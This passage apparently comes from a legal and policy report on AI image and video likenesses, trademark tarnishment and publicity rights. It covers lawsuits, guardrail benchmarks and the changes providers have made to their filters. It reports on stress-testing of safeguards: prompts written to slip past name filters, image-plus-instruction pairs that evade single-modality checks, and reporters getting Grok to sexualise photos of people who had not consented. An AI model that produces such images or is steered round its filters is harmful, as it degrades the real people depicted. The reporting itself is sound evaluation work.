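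Even a strong claim may be hard to enforce against the operator of a nudify app. In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind ClothOff, which a classmate had used to make a fake nude of her when she was 14. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and its operators appear to live in Belarus. She wants a court to order her pictures deleted, but an American court would have difficulty enforcing that order abroad.

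San Francisco's city attorney has had more success with a 2024 suit against the operators of several nudify sites under California's unfair competition law. One operator, Briver, agreed in 2025 to pay $100,000 and stop running such sites. The city did not need to prove that any victim's likeness had commercial value.

### Suits against advertisers

Publicity law works much better against a business that uses a celebrity's fake likeness in its own advertisement. In November 2026 the basketball player LeBron James sued the makers of an AI-powered betting app, alleging that they used AI-generated images of him in promotional material without permission (gen-ai.news, *LeBron James Sues Sports-Betting App for Using AI-Generated Images of Him*, 2026). No ruling has been reported.

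If James proves those facts, he should have a strong claim. The advertiser chose him and used his image to sell its own product, and he could plausibly show what a company would normally pay for his endorsement. The app's use of AI makes little difference, since he would have much the same case if the company had hired an illustrator.

Johnny Cash's estate brought a very similar claim without any AI involved when it sued Coca-Cola in November 2025 over a football advertisement for which an agency had hired a Cash tribute singer, as Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash’s Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025) reports. The estate relied on the ELVIS Act, which covers human imitators as well as voice clones. The influencer's claim against the underwear company EBY over a partly nude AI video shows that publicity law can apply even to a degrading sexual picture when a business uses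 it to sell something.

The article on James's case suggests that such suits may push developers to build stronger safeguards, but that seems doubtful unless the advertiser can pass the cost on to the company that made the tool. A verdict against a betting app would mainly lead advertisers to get permission.

### Japan and India

Courts in Japan and India have developed publicity rights without a dedicated statute, and both countries have begun to apply them to AI voices. In Japan, the anime voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda asked the Tokyo District Court to order TikTok's operator to remove more than 180 videos that used an AI clone of his voice. The account that posted them had over 200,000 followers.

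Tsuda lost on 30 September 2026 because the account and videos had already disappeared. The court did not decide whether anyone had infringed his rights, but it said that using a person's voice without permission to exploit its commercial appeal can infringe publicity rights, because a voice is "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait". The Tokyo Ticker notes that Japanese courts had previously recognised such rights for names and portraits. The defendant was a platform, so the court did not decide whether the maker of a voice-cloning tool would be liable.

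Indian courts have acted faster and more broadly. In September 2023 the Delhi High Court barred 16 named defendants and others not yet identified from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice and catchphrase, including with AI. The judge accepted that people may criticise or satirise a celebrity, but held that they may not tarnish the person's personality. American publicity law has no such rule. The Indian rule would give Kapoor a claim over a humiliating picture even where an American court would protect it as satire.

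The Bombay High Court applied similar reasoning to toolmakers in 2024, in a case brought by the singer Arijit Singh. Some of the defendants offered software that could convert a recording into an imitation of his voice. The court held that offering such a tool without his permission violated his personality rights. A similar ruling in the United States would help Suno's opponents. In 2025 the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of 518 links after the actors Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Abhishek Bachchan complained about fake content, some of it sexual.

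These Indian orders are temporary injunctions, which judges can grant before a trial and sometimes before hearing from the defendant. They can therefore stop a depiction within days, which an ordinary American lawsuit seldom does. But a lawful satirist may have no chance to object until the work has been taken down.

### Final judgments against model makers

Suno has lost one case at first instance, but it concerned copyright. On 31 July 2026, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters. The court ordered Suno to disclose its revenue and pay damages, but has not yet set the amount, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists' proposed class action against Suno*. Suno can still appeal.

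Companies facing likeness claims have had to pay lawyers, and some may have paid private settlements. But public reports of the cases described here show no final judgment or court-ordered damages against a model maker for violating someone's publicity rights.

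## Tests of what image models refuse and what they produce

Companies have put filters on their image models without waiting for courts to decide what they must block, and they publish little about how the filters work. Researchers test the filters by sending many prompts to a service and recording which ones it refuses and what images it produces for the rest.

### Sony's benchmark

Hoag, Modas and colleagues at Sony tested fourteen image models in March 2026 for their paper *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026). Three were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and eleven were commercial services. The researchers chose 201 subjects: 46 celebrities, 39 company logos and 116 fictional characters from comics, cartoons and video games. They prepared nine prompts for each subject, or 1,809 in all. Three prompts named the subject, and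 six only described its appearance, as a user might do by accident or to avoid a filter on names.

A service could refuse a prompt, draw a recognisable brand, person or character, or draw a picture without one. The refusal rate is the share of all prompts that the service rejected with an error message about content moderation. The occurrence rate is the share of all prompts that led to a picture with recognisable protected content. Refused prompts count in the denominator of both rates, so a service that refuses more will usually have a lower occurrence rate.

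| Model or service | Refusal rate | Occurrence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three open-weight models | 0% | 34–44% |
| Stability AI (three services) | about 1% | 38–42% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% |
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% |

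Most of the models produced recognisable content for roughly 30% to 45% of prompts. Nano Banana and DALL·E 3 refused equally often, but Nano Banana produced recognisable content more than twice as often. One likely reason is that OpenAI's software rewrites prompts before DALL·E 3 receives them. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) sent DALL·E 3 prompts that all named a politician, and only 1% of the rewritten versions still did. The user gets a picture of an unspecified politician and no refusal is recorded, so a low refusal rate can make a service look more permissive than it is.

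#### Logos and celebrities

Runway's service and Amazon's two services refused about 80% of the prompts that named a subject, including almost all of those that named a celebrity or character. Nearly all the named prompts they accepted were for logos, which make up about a fifth of the list. They also refused some prompts that contained only a description, so they probably check for more than a list of names.

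Across all kinds of prompt, these three services refused only 1% to 2% of requests for logos, compared with roughly 30% to 70% in the other categories. On average across the fourteen models, logos had the lowest refusal rate and superheroes and villains had the highest. DALL·E 3 was the exception, refusing logos more often than any other category, at 24%. Google's Imagen models refused more than 5% of requests in only one category, superheroes and villains.

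This pattern fits the legal risks, since copying a superhero can cost a company far more than tarnishing a logo. But the test cannot show why companies chose their filters. They may allow logos because many businesses want pictures with their own logo, and a service that refused every logo would lose those customers.

Celebrities had by far the lowest occurrence rate, although services seldom refused requests for them. When the prompt only described a celebrity, the models produced a recognisable one about 8% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for logos. The descriptions explain some of this difference. Short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jawline describe the actor Daniel Craig, but they fit many other men. Hoag and colleagues also suggest that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or altered faces in the finished pictures.

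#### How far to trust the numbers

The researchers used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, instead of human reviewers to judge whether each picture contained recognisable content. They had checked this detector on 14,809 pictures that people had labelled, and it was right 67.7% of the time, not much better than the 54% it would have scored by always answering "no". Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that really contain protected content) with recall (the share of pictures with such content that the detector flags), was 71.3%.

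The detector tended to flag too many pictures, so the true rates may be lower. Some of its apparent errors may come from the labels, because people recorded whether the intended subject was present, while the detector looked for any brand, character or celebrity. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the percentages.

The refusal results are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers could not tell from the error messages what had triggered them, and for Nano Banana they had to count an unspecified error as a refusal. Details they added to the prompts, such as a celebrity's occupation, may also have made the filters more likely to react.

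A more important limit for tarnishment is that every prompt was neutral. A plain picture of the Apple logo doesn't harm Apple's reputation, and a plain portrait of Craig is usually lawful if nobody sells it or advertises with it. The benchmark measures whether a service reacts to famous names and faces, not whether it would block a degrading picture. Hoag and colleagues state that their results are not an assessment of legal risk. Amazon's high refusal rate shows that its filters are strict, but not that they match what the law forbids.

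Sony owns rights of the kind it tested, and one character on the list, Aloy, is the heroine of a video game series it publishes. The company therefore benefits from evidence that other companies' filters are weak, though the paper describes its method in enough detail for a rival to repeat the test.

### Taking brands out of the model

If filters let logos through, a developer might try to remove the brands from the model itself. Malarz and colleagues call this task "unbranding". Unlike ordinary unlearning, it is meant to keep the object, so a request for a running shoe still produces a realistic shoe, but one nobody could link to Nike.

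Their benchmark has 1,759 prompts for twelve brands. For each brand, about 50 prompts give its name and up to 100 only hint at it. The researchers applied existing unlearning methods to three image models, usually retraining a separate copy of the model for each brand. They then measured two things. *B* is the share of pictures in which a judging model still recognised the brand, and *S* is how closely the new picture matched the original, ignoring the branding. The overall score gives them equal weight:

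*U* = ½*S* + ½(1 − *B*)

The best score was 67%, for a method called UCE on Stable Diffusion XL. It reduced the share of pictures with a recognisable brand from 54% to 32%, and its pictures had a similarity of 66% to the unmodified model's. But the unmodified model would score about 73%, because its pictures match themselves perfectly and 46% of them show no recognisable brand. Every method in the study scored lower than the unmodified model would have. A company worried about lawsuits might reasonably give more weight to removing the brand, but it would have to accept badly damaged pictures.

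The researchers also tried the much simpler approach of telling the model in the prompt not to draw the brand. On FLUX.1-dev, this reduced brand presence only from 75% to 73%.

A deployed service can still suppress a particular logo. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) studied brands that appear in pictures unprompted and found that nearly all the models it tested put Apple logos on some laptops, but DALL·E 3 never did. OpenAI may have achieved this through its training data, its prompt rewriting or a filter.

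#### Brands in text

In *LLM Unbranding*, Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues (2026) extended the task to language models, which often name a brand when a general answer would do. Their benchmark has more than 5,300 prompts about 20 brands. They tested four fairly small open-weight models, which named the target brand in 47% to 60% of their answers before any changes.

| Approach | Answers that name the brand | Answers with other brand cues |
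|---|---|---|
| Original models | 47–60% | 37–42% |
| Retraining (four methods) | 35–59% | 23–43% |
| Fixed instruction | 3–20% | 20–23% |
| Searched instruction | 1–9% | 10–22% |

Retraining had little effect here too. Placing a plain instruction not to mention the brand before the user's question worked much better. The researchers then automated the search for a good instruction. One language model wrote up to 24 candidates, another judged the answers each produced, and the five best candidates became the starting point for the next round. An instruction scored well only if the model stopped mentioning the brand and still answered unrelated questions correctly, so one that made the model refuse every question would not have scored well. After the initial round and three rounds of changes, the researchers kept the best instruction for each brand and model.

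Even the best instructions left indirect cues, such as a slogan or a red label with white script, in at least a tenth of answers. They also lowered the score of one model, Mistral, on a test of general knowledge from 64% to 51%.

Ożóg and colleagues write that they don't want to stop models from discussing brands when a brand is relevant, but in one of their own examples the modified model avoids a relevant brand. When a user asks why Coca-Cola has remained a leading soft drink for over a century, the model gives a general account of soft-drink marketing that never mentions the company, although trademark law gives Coca-Cola no right to such an answer.

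Neither study gives developers a dependable way to remove a famous mark from a model by retraining. Instructions worked for text but barely worked for images, and anyone who downloads a model can delete the instructions. Output filters are therefore the main remaining option.

### Real people in sexual scenes

The clearest recent test of whether an image model will produce degrading pictures of real people involved private individuals rather than celebrities. In January 2026, after X announced new limits on Grok's public posts, nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions and said that the people pictured had not consented. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that Grok still produced such pictures.

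The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round of tests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the Reuters reporters had also warned it that the person was especially vulnerable. In a second round about two weeks later, it complied with 29 of 43 requests. With so few requests, the drop from 82% to 67% could be chance, and Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything.

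The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every one. A sample this small cannot give a precise refusal rate for any service, but the contrast is too large to be an accident. The refusals also show that blocking these requests was technically possible at the time, which would make it hard for xAI to argue that no reasonable safeguard existed.

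The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so many of the pictures would probably fall outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The subjects could not easily bring a publicity claim either.

### Politicians

Researchers have tested political pictures more systematically. Greene and colleagues took 200 news headlines about eight American politicians, including Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and turned them into 400 prompts for photographs. They sent all 400 to three services every week for 18 weeks around the 2024 election. OpenAI blocked 17% of the requests, Stability AI blocked 15%, and StarryAI, a smaller service, blocked none.

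The averages don't show how suddenly Stability AI's refusals changed. It blocked almost nothing until late October, then blocked about 64% of the prompts from two weeks before the election until two weeks after it, when it stopped. During those four weeks it blocked 96% of the prompts about people on the presidential tickets. The researchers found no announced policy change that would explain this. A single test in September would have missed that the service was one of the strictest on politicians by election day.

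OpenAI's decisions were erratic in a different way. The researchers wrote two versions of each prompt with the same meaning, and when OpenAI blocked one, it blocked the other only 25% of the time. Only three of the 400 prompts were blocked every week by any service. Neither a politician nor a satirist could have predicted from this record which pictures the filters would stop.

Newer tests suggest that limits on political pictures are still loose. In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, obtained election disinformation from four image tools in 41% of its attempts. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described a more recent test to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Every tool Norden's team tried made some deceptive election images, and the tools sometimes added real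 officials or government seals that nobody requested. A provider cannot so easily blame the user for these additions, as with Getty's unwanted watermarks.

All of these tests count a convincing fake as a failure, which is sensible when the fake would deceive voters. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a set of prompts for testing safety filters, also classes caricatures and parodies of political leaders, and metaphorical criticism of a political system, as risky content. American law protects such pictures more strongly than almost any others. A provider that tuned its filter to score well on this benchmark would block a lot of lawful satire.

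### Brands in degrading scenes

None of these tests measures how often image services refuse to put a famous brand in a sexual or violent scene. The closest evidence on political scenes comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. In *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) asked Google's Nano Banana Pro to illustrate 30 false claims. Five of the claims concerned major brands, and nine involved public figures. The service produced a convincing picture for all 30 on the first attempt.

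One picture showed a Delta Air Lines flight attendant removing a passenger for wearing a MAGA hat. Others put the logos of Coca-Cola, Walmart and Hyundai into false stories. In a picture about the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, the service added the chief executive's name without being asked. Five claims are far too few to estimate a refusal rate for brands, but the pictures are still worrying because viewers could mistake them for real events. For the same reason, Delta might have a better case for defamation than for tarnishment.

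The evidence on violence is only anecdotal. Ricker (2025), in *Google’s Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel*, reports that the same service readily drew Mickey Mouse flying a plane into the Twin Towers. Malarz and colleagues illustrate their paper with a burning Tesla and Coca-Cola in a picture about obesity, but did not count how often models refuse or produce such scenes.

Some benchmarks include both brands and violence but keep them in separate categories. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five video models with 392 pairs of a starting picture and a written instruction. Often the picture and the instruction each looked harmless and became a problem only when combined, such as a picture of two rival candidates with an instruction to make them hug. GPT-4o, a language model that can also interpret images, rated each video's "unsafety", with higher scores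 for worse results.

| Category | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model | Runway Gen-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities and politics | 10.3 | 51.1 | 10.3 |
| Copyright and trademarks | 28.8 | 33.7 | 28.8 |
| Violence | 15.0 | 64.7 | 16.2 |
| Sexual content | 19.0 | 51.3 | 19.0 |

Runway's model had the lowest average score of the five, but copyright and trademarks was its worst category out of ten. This agrees with Sony's finding that companies filter brands less than people. The comparison is rough because Runway's model also followed instructions badly, and a video that fails to show the requested celebrity will look safe. The models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. In the trademark example that Ma and colleagues describe, a person holds up a phone with an Apple logo, which would hardly degrade the brand.

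The study's most useful result for providers is that filters that checked only the text or only the starting picture failed about 80% of the time in seven of the ten categories. Brand owners face the same problem when a user uploads an innocent picture of a mascot with an instruction that doesn't name it.

A test of tarnishing pictures would need to separate refusals caused by the brand from refusals caused by the scene. Models differ widely in how much violent or sexual material they produce even when no brand is involved. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that explicit prompts led to flagged sexual images 46% of the time on one open model and about 10% on several others. Researchers could send each service the same violent scene with a famous mascot, an invented mascot and no mascot. If the service refused all three equally often, its filter would be responding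 to the violence, and only a higher refusal rate for the famous mascot would show that the company was protecting the brand.

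## How deployed services changed their limits

A test like Sony's measures a service's filters at one moment. The history of live services shows when companies changed their filters and who had complained beforehand, which is some evidence of whether trademark and publicity law influence those filters.

### Cartoon characters and the word "Disney"

In October 2023, people used Microsoft's Bing Image Creator to make pictures of cartoon and video-game characters, including Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Kirby, flying an airliner towards the World Trade Center, according to Mezha.Media's *Bing users created an image of the 9/11 attack* (2023). Writers at The Verge made a similar picture of Nintendo's Mario. Microsoft blocked the phrases "World Trade Center", "Twin Towers" and "9/11" but apparently did not block the characters' names. It told The Verge that it was adding guardrails but did not comment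 on whether it had recently blocked anything about the towers. The OECD's *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the episode as harm to communities and a violation of human rights, but trademark law played no visible part in it.

Trademark played a part in Microsoft's changes to Bing Image Creator. People had been making fake film posters with Disney and Pixar logos since at least May, and in October Pixar-style pictures about Hitler and the Holocaust spread from the message board 4chan, as 404 Media reports. In early November, users of X began posting realistic Pixar posters that starred their dogs (TechSpot's *Fake Disney posters prompt Microsoft to reprogram Bing Image Creator*). By about 17 November, Microsoft had blocked the word "Disney" in prompts. The Financial Times reported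 that Disney had asked Microsoft to stop users from infringing its trademarks, according to Cartoon Brew's *Disney Asked Microsoft To Prevent AI Users From Infringing Its Trademarks*. Microsoft soon allowed the word again and altered the logos in the pictures instead, though 404 Media found that users could still get accurate ones.

This is the clearest case of a trademark complaint changing a filter, and the change came within about two weeks of the dog posters. Disney reportedly complained about infringement, which makes sense because a perfect logo on a fake poster could persuade people that Disney had made it. The company may also have worried about tarnishment. *Disney Has Taken Notice of AI Generated Pixar Posters*, from the Allard School of Law, says many of the posters were meant to offend and used the logo because of Disney's family-friendly image. But Microsoft blocked the name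 only after the harmless dog posters had become popular, and a garbled logo doesn't stop someone from making a Pixar-style film poster about the Holocaust.

### Disney's letter to Character.AI

Disney made a more explicit argument about reputation in a September 2025 cease-and-desist letter to Character.AI. Users of that service create chatbots that talk like real or fictional people, including Disney characters. Disney cited findings by two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, that chatbots on the service engaged in "grooming and sexual exploitation". Axios' *Scoop* (2025) describes long-term damage to the brand as a main concern, beyond any financial loss.

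In a complaint against Character.AI, the Kentucky Attorney General quotes Disney's claim that the chatbots were "extraordinarily damaging Disney's reputation and goodwill", which is in substance a tarnishment argument. MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025) records that Disney also alleged confusion, because consumers might "falsely believe that Disney has licensed these characters".

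Character.AI removed Disney's characters within about two weeks of the letter. It told Reuters that users had created all the characters on its service, and that it had removed Disney's because rights holders should decide how people interact with their property. This is the closest public episode to a successful tarnishment demand against an AI company, but Disney also relied on copyright, and was already suing Midjourney and the Chinese company MiniMax for infringement. Character.AI also had its own reasons to remove children's characters from a service that campaigners were calling dangerous to children. Because it complied, no court considered whether the reputational claim was sound.

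Removing a chatbot called Mickey Mouse from a catalogue is much easier than filtering an image model's output. The operator can search for the name and delete the entry, whereas an image provider has to recognise the character in each new picture the model generates.

### OpenAI lets users depict public figures

OpenAI's largest change to its rules on depicting real people loosened them. For its DALL·E image models, OpenAI used technical measures intended to prevent any picture of a public figure. In March 2025, when it added image generation to GPT-4o, it began to allow pictures of adult public figures who had not opted out. Willison's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* quotes the safety document that describes the new approach. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic pictures of underage public figures, as well as erotic, violent and hateful pictures that broke its rules.

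Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the decision that week in an essay, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Jang wrote that the company did not want to decide who was "important enough" to protect, and that news and satire were hard to separate from the interests of the person depicted. Jang also argued that broad bans feel safe because nobody sees the jokes and ideas they prevent. The Decoder offers another explanation, that OpenAI may have felt pressure to keep up with rivals such as xAI, which imposed fewer restrictions.

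OpenAI's old ban went well beyond publicity law, so the company could relax it at little legal risk. The opt-out also gives people more protection than the law does, since a senator could use it to prevent satire that a court would protect. But people have to know about the opt-out and request it, and until they do, the model can draw them.

### Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2, its video model, on 30 September 2025 together with a social app. Its policy required living people to opt in, which users did by recording their face and voice as a "cameo" and choosing who else could make videos with it. Cartoon characters were available by default, and users quickly made offensive clips, including one of SpongeBob giving a speech as a dictator, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*.

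Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in *Sora update #1* to give rights holders control over their characters "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". He also offered them a share of revenue and said many of them were excited by "interactive fan fiction". The studios had complained mainly about copyright. The filters that blocked even public-domain characters followed soon afterwards.

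#### Bryan Cranston

The opt-in policy for living people did not always work. During the app's invite-only launch, users generated the voice and face of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. Cranston went to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. He, the union, OpenAI and the main talent agencies later said in a joint statement that opt-in had been OpenAI's policy "from the start" and that the company regretted the "unintentional generations" (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). OpenAI also agreed to work with the union and agencies on stronger guardrails (TheWrap, *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*).

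This took about three weeks from launch and did not require a lawsuit. Cranston had considerable bargaining power. Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency had already opted their clients out of Sora, and United Talent called the app "exploitation, not innovation". A narrator or stage actor without an agency would have had less bargaining power, even with the same legal claim. Cranston's complaint did not change the policy, because he was asking OpenAI to enforce a rule it already had.

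#### Martin Luther King Jr.

Sora had no equivalent rule for the dead. Users made realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and acting out racial stereotypes, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). King's estate complained, and on 16 October OpenAI announced it was blocking videos of him. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but that families should ultimately have control. Estate representatives could now ask OpenAI to block a likeness.

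King's daughter Bernice argued that many states recognize publicity rights that let heirs control a dead person's likeness, and she dismissed many of the videos as "foolishness" that did not amount to free speech (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). The estate also had a good precedent from 1982, when Georgia's highest court let it stop a company from selling plastic busts of King.

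Sora's block on videos of King is the change to a live service that publicity law most plausibly influenced. His estate would still have had trouble in court, because Sora's users were posting the clips without being paid. King's standing and the press coverage probably contributed a good deal to the block. Other families did not succeed as quickly. Robin Williams's daughter publicly asked people to stop sending her videos of him, and *Forgiveness Before Permission* notes that OpenAI continued to allow depictions of dead celebrities after it had tightened its rules for living people.

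By March 2026 Sora was checking prompts, video frames and audio transcripts. OpenAI said it took measures to block music that imitated living artists and depictions of public figures, except those who had set up their own likeness in the app. People who had set up a likeness had more control over it than publicity law gives anyone. They could see every video made with it, including other users' drafts, and delete any of them. They could also turn on stricter limits that kept them out of "embarrassing situations".

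### The end of Sora and of the Disney licence

OpenAI published those rules on 23 March 2026 and announced the next day that it was closing Sora. AP (2026) recalled the alarm that the app had caused in Hollywood, but OpenAI said it wanted to concentrate on robotics and software agents, according to City AM's *OpenAI shuts Sora and drops Disney deal in AI reset*. Downloads had fallen 45% by January. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* places the closure among cuts to "side projects" that used a lot of computing power. The plan to bring Sora back also suggests that OpenAI did not close it because of a lost legal argument.

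Sora's closure ended a licence that might have shown another way to set filters. Disney had agreed to let Sora users generate more than 200 of its characters and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that no money changed hands. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that Disney was to be paid entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares. Under a licence, the provider has a reason to draw Mickey Mouse, and the owner can prohibit particular scenes by contract without having to prove that they would damage the brand.

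In August 2026 Disney made a different kind of deal with TikTok. It lets creators use material from hundreds of films by Pixar, Marvel and other Disney brands (Bi, 2026, *Sora关门、TikTok开门*). Existing films are much safer for a brand owner than a model that can put the same characters into any scene a user describes.

### Grok and sexual images

In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. AI Forensics, a European research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", of whom 81% appeared to be women (Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*). About 6% of the images showed public figures, and the group identified more than 350 of them.

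The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*). It examined 20,000 of 4.6 million posts and judged 65% of those images sexualised and 0.5% likely to depict children (Particle, *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*). Multiplying those shares by 4.6 million gives the estimated totals.

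If the sample was random, the sampling error in the figure for children would be only about 4,500 either way. The definition matters more, because the researchers did not assess whether the people shown had consented. The three million figure is therefore a count of sexualised pictures and not of victims, though even a small fraction of it would be a very large number.

Regulators and governments responded within days.

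| January 2026 | Pressure on X and xAI | New restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January; the data-protection regulator also asks for information | None |
| 9 January | xAI replies to Ofcom | Only paying users can use the image feature |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation; Malaysia's block on Grok is in effect | None |
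| By 15 January | British ministers promise new laws; Indonesia has also announced a block | No edits that put real people in revealing clothes, even for paying users; blocks by location where such images are illegal |

Ofcom said it was concerned that the pictures of undressed people "may amount to intimate image abuse or pornography", according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). California opened an investigation soon afterwards (SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*). None of these authorities needed to prove fame or commercial use. Ashley St. Clair sued the same month, too late to have prompted the first restriction.

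xAI's first restriction was to charge for the feature. This may have reduced its use and made users easier to identify, but it also meant that xAI was selling the ability to undress people in images, which would have helped a plaintiff who had to prove commercial use.

The second restriction was less strict in practice than on paper. It reportedly applied to Grok's public replies on X but not to the separate Grok assistant, and on the morning of 15 January people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate pictures of real people in swimwear (Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026)). The nine reporters who tested Grok after the announcement still got sexualised or humiliating pictures from most of their requests. Ofcom said its investigation would continue despite the new limits.

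### Campaign videos

Political campaigns were using generated likenesses well before the 2026 elections. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee posted a fake video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, saying a sentence he had actually said in a news interview.

In the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, supporters of Spencer Pratt, a former reality-television star, made AI videos that cast him as a superhero. The filmmaker Charles Curran made a video imitating a Batman film, with the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, as the Joker and Governor Gavin Newsom eating cake. Pratt's campaign said it had not commissioned the video, but Pratt reposted it, according to TheWrap's *AI-Generated Spencer Pratt Ad Sees Gavin Newsom Eat Cake*. On 13 May Pratt also posted an AI parody of an attack ad against himself, made to look like Bass's work (Washington Examiner's *Spencer Pratt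 trolls Karen Bass with fake attack ad* (2026)).

Pratt's rivals criticized his AI campaign ads on political grounds. Bass's spokesperson accused him of doing "his best Trump impression", and another candidate, Nithya Raman, said he was promoting a technology that was destroying Hollywood jobs. Neither statement, as quoted in FOX 11's *Spencer Pratt’s viral AI campaign ads spark buzz*, mentions a right to one's likeness.

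The Miami Herald's *Batman, AI and the LA race* (2026) reports that the videos raised questions about California law. That law offered Bass little help. The state's publicity statute exempts political campaigns, its ban on deceptive election content was no longer in force, and the surviving disclosure rule would not normally apply to a supporter like Curran. Batman's owner would have had a weak tarnishment claim, for much the same reason that MasterCard's claim against Ralph Nader was weak, though a copyright claim might have been stronger.

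OpenAI bans the use of its services for political campaigning, so a campaign that ordered a Batman video from one of its models would break its terms. The ban is difficult to enforce because a prompt for Batman chasing the Joker through Los Angeles may not mention an election, and the same clip could be a campaign advertisement or a fan's joke, depending on who posts it. Around the 2024 election, Stability AI suddenly blocked depictions of politicians without explanation. This blunter method also stops news illustrations and satire.

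### Why the causes remain uncertain

Several kinds of pressure preceded almost every one of these changes.

| Change | Main ground of complaint | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft blocks "Disney" | Trademark infringement | Copyright risk; Holocaust pictures; viral posters |
| Character.AI removes Disney characters | Copyright, confusion and reputation | Reports of harm to children |
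| OpenAI blocks videos of King | The estate's control of his likeness | Press coverage; King's public standing |
| OpenAI strengthens protection for Cranston and other performers | Use without consent | Agencies whose clients OpenAI might want in the app |
| X restricts Grok's image edits | Laws on intimate images and child abuse | National blocks; public disgust |

The timing of a new limit doesn't show what caused it. It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft would have blocked "Disney" without Disney's request, and companies seldom explain their filters. When they do, as in the joint statements about King and Cranston, both sides have negotiated the wording.

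The public record is also a biased sample, because reporters will probably miss disputes handled by private letter. A brand that sends one may get its name added to a blocklist, in which case the law has worked without outsiders learning of it, or it may get no reply.

The law may also have its largest effect before a product launches, and a history of changes leaves out restrictions that were there from the start. Sora required living people to opt in from its first day, so complaints about Sora cannot explain that rule. OpenAI's lawyers may have been thinking of publicity claims, or the company may have expected that a video app full of unauthorised celebrities would cause a scandal.

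Grok provides the best evidence of how quickly a service changed its limits. X had left Grok's image feature open to everyone while users produced sexualised pictures on an enormous scale, but it imposed two restrictions within ten days of Ofcom's first contact. That timing fits pressure from regulators better than pressure from private lawsuits, although the threat of losing whole countries as markets may have mattered just as much.

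### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI's current rules protect people much more clearly than brands. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit non-consensual intimate content, defamation, impersonation and political campaigning. They also prohibit using a person's photorealistic image or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". That wording seems to allow an obvious caricature of a senator.

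OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated a week earlier, are stricter. They bar customers from using the image and video features to reproduce anyone's likeness "without express consent and all necessary rights". Read literally, this bans even a friendly satirical portrait of a president, which neither the usage policies nor publicity law would prohibit. It is also hard to reconcile with the opt-out approach of 2025, under which OpenAI's model would draw a public figure who had never been asked for consent. The stricter wording may mainly serve to make the user responsible if someone sues.

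The usage policies do not mention trademarks or specifically protect a brand's reputation. They do prohibit attempts to infringe intellectual property, and a degrading picture of a mascot might also break the general rules on violence or terrorism.

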